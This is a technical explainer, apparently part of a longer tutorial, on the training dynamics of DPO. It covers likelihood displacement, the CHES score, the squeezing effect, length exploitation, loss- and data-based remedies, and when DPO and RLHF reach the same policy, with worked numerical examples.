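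A developer can't detect the decline from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs and the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss didn't predict the win rate any better. Both statistics measure how the policy ranks existing responses, while the win rate depends on the responses it generates.

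These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports a more recent test, also small, that shows how the problem can build up over several rounds of training. The test ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B at β = 0.1, with 10% of the labels flipped. The win rate peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Because the reference model changes each round, β limits only how far the policy moves within a round, and several moderate steps can take it far from the original model.

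### Length exploitation

Some of the drift is predictably toward longer answers, because people often prefer them and DPO exaggerates this preference. Park and colleagues (2024), cited by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, found that responses kept getting longer during DPO training after their quality had stopped improving.

To measure the effect, they generated responses to held-out prompts and tested how well length alone predicted each response's log-ratio. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and it explained more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. If so, raising β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but length accounts for a larger share of the remaining change.

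Park and colleagues proposed a correction for length in the training objective. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied it to the 2.8B model, it improved length-adjusted win rates, but the model did worse than with standard DPO at low KL divergences. The win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

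## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin, so both responses can lose probability while the loss falls. In the earlier single-pair example, training raised the preferred response's log-probability from −50 to −45 and lowered the rejected one's from −48 to −58. If they moved to −55 and −68 instead, the margin would still be 15 and the loss at β = 0.1 would still be 0.20. But the preferred response would be 148 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected response about 485 million times less likely.

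Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over a training run, even though the loss has gone down. Accuracy statistics don't reveal it because a policy can rank a pair correctly while both responses lose probability (*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026). A better warning sign is a negative average implicit reward for the preferred responses (−0.5 in the example).

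Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses gain whatever the two labelled ones lose. Whether this does any harm depends on which responses gain.

### How an update can lower the response it favours

Every DPO update includes a push to raise the preferred response's log-probability. But the same parameters determine both responses, so the push against the rejected one also affects the preferred one. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

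$$\text{preferred: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The margin changes by the difference, $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The preferred response loses probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. For example, if $g_w$ = (1, 0) and $g_l$ = (2, 1), the preferred response changes by −1, the rejected response by −3 and the margin by +2.

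Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, and preference datasets contain many similar responses. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the preferred answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another of the paper's examples, both answers are "Female." That pair has no effect on training, because the two gradients are identical and cancel.

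### Experiments with one-word answers

Earlier work had blamed likelihood displacement on small models, on interference between training examples, or on the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on just one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

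| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
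| | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred response's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to tokens that differ from "Yes" only in a capital letter or a leading space. In the harmful cases, the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing. For example, training Llama to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made it more likely to answer "No". The researchers found similar results with IPO and with base models that had no supervised fine-tuning.

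### Why "Yes" can gain from "No over Never"

A token's unembedding is its row of weights in the model's final layer. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its unembedding and the current hidden state, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar unembeddings. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of No's unembedding minus Never's, which raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

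In a simplified example, each unembedding has two numbers, and the first measures how negative the word is. The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (−1, 1). If the hidden state moves by this amount, the result is:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
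| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from it makes the hidden state less negative, which favors "Yes" over "No". The odds of "No" over "Never" still improve from 16 to 1 to about 118 to 1, which lowers the loss.

Training also changes the unembeddings, and in the single-token case this change on its own always makes the preferred token more likely. Whether the token's probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden state freely. Their theorems cover the direction of change at a given moment, not over a whole run.

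### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter too. The theory leads to a measure of how similar the two responses in a pair look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, add up the model's hidden states over all positions in each response, which gives one vector per response. Then take the dot product of the two vectors and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's vector:

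$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h(x, y_{w,<k}), \quad H_l = \sum_{k} h(x, y_{l,<k})$$

Here $h(x, y_{<k})$ is the hidden state just before token k. The formula matches the condition on gradients above, except that summed hidden states replace the gradients. A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

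To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each subset separately. In all the models they tested, the preferred responses' log-probability fell more in subsets with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring subset, it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden states, didn't predict the falls.

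Part of the score's success may come from response length. Dot products between hidden states are almost always positive (over 99% of them for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score by adding more positive terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. The researchers therefore filter data with a version of the score that averages the hidden states over each response instead of adding them.

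### Training a model to refuse made it comply

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from an experiment that tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both were of the same type, a small reward model chose between them.

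DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No preference pair favored a helpful response over a refusal, so the drop doesn't reflect the trade-off between the two that often occurs in safety training.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Those pairs resemble "No over Never". They indicate which refusal the reward model scored higher, but not whether to refuse, and separating two refusals can shift probability towards compliance. Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

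Length-normalised CHES scores were higher for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement.

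### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation for the fall, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. Lowering a token's score frees very little probability if the token had very little to begin with. But the gradient also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

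The next table shows one small training step with a fixed hidden state. The last two columns are changes in log-probability, in relative units:

| Token | Probability | Push D down | Push D down and B up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.81 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.52 | −1.19 |

Training only to make D less likely also makes B and C less likely, and A alone gains probability. If B is the preferred response, it loses probability to A, a token that nobody labelled.

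Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. During training they tracked the probabilities of the labelled responses, paraphrases of them, answers to other questions, and random text. None of these gained probability during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they looked up the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The average log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training was concentrating probability on what the model already tended to write, which may be why overtrained models repeat phrases.

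Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the full explanation, because DPO also pushes the preferred token up. With a fixed hidden state and one-token responses, this push and the downward push on the rejected token together cancel the squeeze, as the last column of the table shows, and they prove that the preferred token never loses probability. The objection is mathematically fair, but it depends on both pushes acting at the same position after the same text. Once two longer responses differ by a word, their later tokens follow different text, so the cancellation is no longer exact and squeezing may still contribute.

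The two accounts also differ on which pairs do the most damage. CHES picks out pairs with similar responses, while squeezing is worst when the rejected response is very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, attributes the problem to these "easy negatives" and finds that DPO's weight, σ(−βΔ), often doesn't suppress their gradients enough. The refusal experiment fits the similarity account better, because the model had written both responses, so the rejected ones weren't especially unlikely at the start. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO keeps making rejected responses less likely, which strengthens the squeeze later in training, so both mechanisms could operate in the same run. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats squeezing and the joint fall of both responses as separate patterns, because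 the same improvement in a pair's margin can come from very different changes in the two responses' probabilities.

### When the fall is harmless

Some fall is expected even if training works perfectly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues made this argument in *From r to Q*. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the dataset's preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples is

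$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which is zero before training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. In the three-response example from the derivation of DPO, the best policy itself lowers the average by 0.33 nats. It makes response A less likely, and A accounts for half of the reference model's output.

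To check whether the fall does any harm, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates in their summarisation experiments against the fall in the log-probability of held-out preferred summaries. As the log-probability fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that a fall is "even necessary for improvement" under the standard procedure. The plot doesn't quite establish that, because both quantities change as the policy moves away from the reference model, but it does show that a moderate fall is compatible with better summaries.

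*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that raising the likelihood of the better responses did not reliably improve a model's win rate. The best models also weren't those with the highest likelihood for better responses and the lowest for worse ones. The better response in the dataset is only one of many good answers, so a model can shift toward a different good answer without getting worse.

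Whether displacement is harmful depends on the task. A maths problem has far fewer acceptable responses than a request for a story, so almost any probability that leaves a correct solution is likely to end up on a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may be why several earlier studies found that DPO lowered scores in maths and reasoning. They also say that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary chat training, where DPO has a good record. Safety training is riskier because probability that leaves a refusal can move to compliance with a harmful request, which the developer wants to prevent.

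A developer can't tell from the log-probability of the preferred responses whether a fall is harmful. In the one-word experiments, the largest fall was harmless, while the much smaller fall in Gemma's probability of "No" was partly harmful. The developer has to generate responses during training and check what has replaced the preferred ones.

### What beta can and can't change

For a single pair, changing β can't turn a fall in the preferred response's probability into a rise. The update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, and β and the weight σ(−βΔ) multiply both pushes by the same positive number. This changes the size of the update but not its direction. If the steps are small, the model passes through the same sequence of policies at any β.

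β does affect how far along that sequence training goes. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the preferred response loses one nat for every three nats of margin. By the time the policy predicts an 82% preference, the preferred response has lost 1 nat at β = 0.5, 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. Raising β or stopping earlier therefore limits the damage, but it also limits what the policy learns. With many pairs, β also affects which of them still produce strong updates late in training, so it can change the direction of the combined update. Even then, it doesn't specifically protect the preferred responses.

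### Remedies in the loss

Changing the loss can protect them more directly. The simplest way is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, with some weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), penalises the preferred response only if it becomes less likely than under the reference model. It replaces the margin Δ in the DPO loss with

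$$\Delta - \lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}\right)$$

DPO-Shift weakens the push against the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - f\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}$$

The two policies from the opening example have the same DPO loss, but each remedy gives a lower loss to the one that makes the preferred response more likely. At β = 0.1, the losses are:

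| Loss | Preferred rises (−45, −58) | Preferred falls (−55, −68) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO plus supervised loss, λ = 0.05 | 2.45 | 2.95 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.20 | 1.31 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The supervised loss keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred response, while DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows. For the pair of gradients above, (1, 0) and (2, 1), the preferred response becomes more likely when λ exceeds βσ(−βΔ). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.018 at a margin of 15. So even a small λ can eventually reverse the fall in probability, but a larger β requires a larger λ at the start.

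In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised loss prevented the drop in refusal rates, though filtering by CHES raised the rates more. Other evidence suggests that keeping the preferred response likely isn't enough to preserve the model's abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a supervised term largely stopped the preferred responses from losing likelihood, but content errors still rose steadily during training. The study didn't include a run without the term, so it's unclear how far the likelihood would otherwise have fallen. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation* also warns that a supervised loss can raise the likelihood too far and lower performance. Such a loss rewards copying the preferred response in full, including its flaws.

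DPO-Positive avoids some of this because its penalty disappears once the preferred response returns to its reference probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared it with DPO plus a supervised loss and with a new variant, N-DPO, on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. The three methods preserved scores on standard benchmarks about equally well. N-DPO preserved them better than ordinary DPO, and on Llama it raised them by over 3% on average over the starting model.

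The push against rejected responses may be worth keeping, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. DPO-Shift weakens that push. Yang and colleagues show that, after one step, the preferred response's log-probability exceeds its value under DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times $g_w\cdot g_l$. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3 8B, so the change usually makes the preferred response more likely than it would be under DPO. But the change also reduced the margin for 82% of pairs, so they recommend an f close to 1.

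An f close to 1 may not be enough for the worst pairs. If the gradients are (1, 0) for the preferred response and (2, 1) for the rejected one, the preferred response's probability still falls unless f is below 0.5. But Yang and colleagues found that, on average, DPO-Shift largely reduced the displacement. It could also beat DPO on MT-Bench, and it consistently beat DPO in a direct comparison of responses, with both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The *GAW-PO* control run that roughly halved the penalty on rejected responses was in effect DPO-Shift with a much smaller f, and it beat that paper's DPO baseline.

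*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) moves further from DPO by searching for helpful parameter changes without using a gradient. A change counts as favourable if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a larger margin alone isn't enough.

### Remedies in the data

Filtering by CHES removes the pairs that cause the problem without changing the loss. It gave the best result in the refusal experiment but discarded at least 85% of the data. Discarding that much is reasonable when most pairs compare two refusals and teach the model nothing about refusing. But two good answers to an ordinary question may also be similar, and the developer may want to teach the model exactly the difference between them. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps in general chat training. For safety data, a developer could probably get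 much of the benefit by dropping pairs in which both responses refuse or neither does, since those tend to have the highest CHES scores.

Ren and Sutherland propose the opposite kind of preparation. Before DPO, they fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down, which weakens the squeeze. The table gives win rates against a model that had the usual fine-tuning followed by the same amount of DPO:

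| Passes of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse responses made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but it was ahead after two passes of DPO. The size of that lead differs between the two judges, and it is small with Claude as the judge. The method would also be hard to justify for safety training, because it would first teach the model to write harmful responses.

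## When do DPO and RLHF reach the same policy?

DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the exact optimum and the network can represent it. That policy may still favour the worse of two responses if the reference model strongly favours it, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the network can't represent the optimal policy, DPO and RLHF generally reach different policies, and either method can produce the better one.

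### Models that rank pairs wrongly

The optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(reward gap/β), which may be too small a factor to reverse a wrong ranking. In the earlier two-response example, the factor is too small at any β above 0.72. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of real models, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The implicit reward's accuracy is a looser measure, because it counts a pair as correct if training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, even if the rejected one is still more likely.

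Most of the preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. They also calculated the accuracy each model would have at the exact optimum, using the AlpacaFarm validation set and the share of raters who preferred each response. The table gives the median over a range of β values. The last two columns use rankings by average log-probability per token.

| Model | Actual | At the optimum | Actual, per token | At the optimum, per token |
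|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The accuracies of 40% to 42% are below chance, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Averaging over tokens brings the models just above chance. The figures for the optimum are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as a near-certain preference, strong enough to reverse almost any wrong ranking, even though small groups of raters are often unanimous by chance.

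Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the Pythia run, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

To see why so few pairs switch, let c be the rejected response's log-probability minus the preferred one's under the reference model. The ranking switches once the margin Δ exceeds c, which means that the loss on the pair has to fall below −log σ(βc). The optimum itself ranks the pair correctly only if the reward gap exceeds βc. At β = 0.1, this gives:

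| c | Loss at which the ranking switches | Share of people who must agree for the optimum to switch it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

If the reference model makes one response $e^{50}$ times less likely than another, that response will still be the less likely one after training unless almost everyone prefers it. Ratios this large are common between long texts.

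Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first in their DPO runs. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a low ranking accuracy doesn't make a model bad.

### Is the equivalence conditional?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from wrong rankings. They state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every preference pair satisfies

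$$\log\pi_{ref}(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{ref}(y_l|x) \;>\; -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the reference gap. They argue that when this gap is too negative, RLHF still maximises reward minus the KL penalty, while DPO optimises only for a relative advantage over the reference model.

The inequality correctly describes when the RLHF optimum ranks a pair as most people do. But a failure of the condition doesn't give DPO a different optimum. Suppose that a share p of people prefer $y_w$. The average DPO loss over their labels is

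$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is σ(reward gap), so the best margin is the reward gap divided by β. RLHF has the same margin at its optimum, whichever response the reference model favours.

The two-response example shows this with numbers. The reference probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and the reward gap is 1. At β = 1 the reference gap is −1.39, and the condition requires more than −1, so it fails. The average DPO loss for different policies is:

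| Probability of the better response | Margin Δ | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (reference model) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.40 (RLHF optimum) | 1 | 0.582 |
| 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.596 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 0.855 |

DPO's loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, even though that policy still favours the worse response. Changing the policy enough to correct the ranking would raise the loss. Chen and colleagues had already derived a single formula for the optimum of both methods, which also covers wrongly ranked pairs.

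The proof that the condition is necessary mishandles the labels. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, raise the odds of the preferred response slightly, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they include only the labels in favour of $y_w$. In the example, 27% of the labels go the other way, and at the optimum the two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so it would apply equally to a pair that satisfies the condition, for which DPO and RLHF agree by the other half of the theorem.

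An appendix to the paper concedes that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimum favours. The remaining argument is that DPO's loss always pushes the margin towards infinity, while RLHF stops at a finite value. DPO's margin does grow without limit when all the labels on a pair agree, which is the problem Azar and colleagues described. But that problem doesn't depend on how the reference model ranks the pair, and RLHF has it too if the reward model fits the labels perfectly.

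### Weak gradients

The paper's argument about training is stronger. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model but still favour the rejected response. The DPO weight σ(−βΔ) shrinks as a policy moves through this region, so they argue that training can stall before the policy comes to favour the chosen response.

How much this matters depends on the reference gap, c. At β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. By the time the ranking switches, it has fallen to 0.45 if c = 2 and to 0.007 if c = 50. DPO therefore slows down sharply on pairs that the reference model ranks badly wrong. On many of those pairs, though, the RLHF optimum also keeps the reference model's ranking, so the slowdown is appropriate.

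They acknowledge that RLHF would also favour the rejected response here, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. They argue that RLHF is at least transparent, because a developer can trace the problem to a strong penalty or a poor reward model and fix it, whereas DPO's loss curve doesn't show the problem. That's a fair complaint about the usual training statistics, but DPO already computes the log-probabilities of both responses, so software can log the ranking accuracy with almost no extra computation. A developer can also lower β in either method.

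Yang and colleagues measured how often the condition fails for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. At β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs failed. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the average reward gap divided by β was only 0.20. An average reward gap of 0.02 would mean that people prefer the better response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores probably aren't on the Bradley–Terry scale. But correcting the scale wouldn't make failures rare. With a reward gap of 1, about 37% of pairs would still fail if the reference gaps are roughly normally distributed. Some of these failures are presumably due only to the lengths of the responses.

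### Constrained Preference Optimization

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In the loss, this raises the margin that DPO aims for:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - m\big), \qquad m = \frac{\gamma}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} + \frac{\gamma}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}$$

In the two-response example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, m is 0.625. The best margin rises from 1 to 1.63, and the better response gets a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.40 under DPO and RLHF. CPO corrects the ranking by overriding part of the KL penalty, so its optimum differs from that of standard RLHF.

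The formula can't be applied literally to long responses. A 200-token response may have a probability of about $10^{-60}$, which would make m about $10^{59}$ at the γ of 0.25 used in the experiments. The implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, which the theory doesn't cover. A second method, E-CPOC, replaces the bonus with a minimum gap between the two log-probabilities, but the paper reports no experiments with it.

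CPO did slightly better than DPO in the main comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO.

The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference model. They fine-tuned it on rejected responses from part of the dataset, then ran each method on the remaining pairs:

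| Share of data used to damage the model | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The win rates are length-controlled, but they come from a newer judge model than the main comparison, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. CPO clearly recovers better from a bad starting point, but it's less clear that the condition explains why. Training on rejected responses makes a model worse in many ways, and DPO's score doesn't fall steadily as more pairs fail the condition.

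Another of their experiments counts against that explanation. They ran DPO with every negative reference gap set to zero, which removes the low targets. This version scored 23.9% with an undamaged reference model, while CPO scored 34.0% with the same judge. If low targets were the main problem, removing them should have brought DPO closer to CPO. CPO may work partly because it targets larger margins in general. Its γ was also the best of seven values on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which probably inflates CPO's score.

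### When the model can't express the true reward

So far, the policy could be any distribution over responses. If no setting of a real network's parameters gives an implicit reward that matches the true reward, DPO is misspecified. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones:

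$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer i to j, and $p^\theta_{ij}$ is the model's prediction. This follows from the DPO loss because cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a constant. If the model can match every preference, the sum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, minimizing the sum gives up accuracy on the pairs that appear least often in the dataset.

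Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta \;\propto\; \big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

The reference model has θ = 0, so all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 2. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are βθ, −βθ and 0. Response 1 therefore ranks above response 3 only when θ is positive, which also puts response 2, the best one, last.

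Suppose almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the probabilities are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The expected reward drops from its starting value to 1.968, even with unlimited labels and exact optimisation.

If RLHF's reward model can give each response its own score, it recovers all three rewards, as long as the dataset has enough comparisons to connect them. RLHF then looks for the best θ under the true reward. For small changes in θ, the expected reward changes by −θ/3 and the KL divergence is θ²/3. Maximising −θ/3 − βθ²/3 gives

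$$\theta = -\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

At β = 10 this is −0.05, and the expected reward is about 2.017. With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, RLHF can't end up below the starting reward, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, which incurs no penalty.

The result of DPO depends on which pairs people happened to compare. Still at β = 10:

| Comparisons mostly between | DPO's θ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
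|---|---|---|---|
| Responses 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| Responses 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| Responses 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| All pairs equally | −0.04 | 2.014 | 2.008 |

When most of the comparisons are between responses 2 and 3, the expected reward is highest, but the policy moves so far from the reference model that its penalised score is below the reference model's score of 2. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO reaches nearly the same policy as RLHF.

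The changes are small because β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference model. At an ordinary β of 0.1, training DPO on comparisons between responses 1 and 3 would bring θ to 10. The DPO policy would then almost always give response 1, with a reward of 2, while RLHF would almost always give response 2, with a reward of 3.

The problem comes from having one parameter for three responses. Better coverage wouldn't help, since the reference model already gives each response a probability of one third. Language models have billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so an exact match with the true reward is unlikely. The example doesn't show how large the resulting error is in practice.

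### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, an offset δ, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy can't express. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would have no effect on the policy if RLHF used them as a reward. Near the reference model, this means

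$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{ref}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{ref}(y|x)\big] = 0$$

In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so the offsets of responses 1 and 2 must be equal. At β = 10 and θ = −0.05, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards minus 1. Every predicted preference is now correct, and no other θ achieves this, so the counts no longer matter.

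AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large β. Gopalan and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and 5 comparisons for each other pair. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and AuxDPO reached −0.50, values that match β = 1. The exact RLHF solution at β = 1 is about −1.0, so the AuxDPO result had the right sign but only about half the magnitude. The approximation would be even less accurate at β = 0.1.

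AuxDPO's restriction is also difficult to apply to large models. It consists of one equation for each trainable parameter, and an 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. Enforcing the restriction exactly on those responses would generally force all the offsets to zero. The implementation instead applies a soft penalty within each batch and adds a small bonus for nonzero offsets. This differs enough from the theory that it's hard to know whether the offsets correct misspecification.

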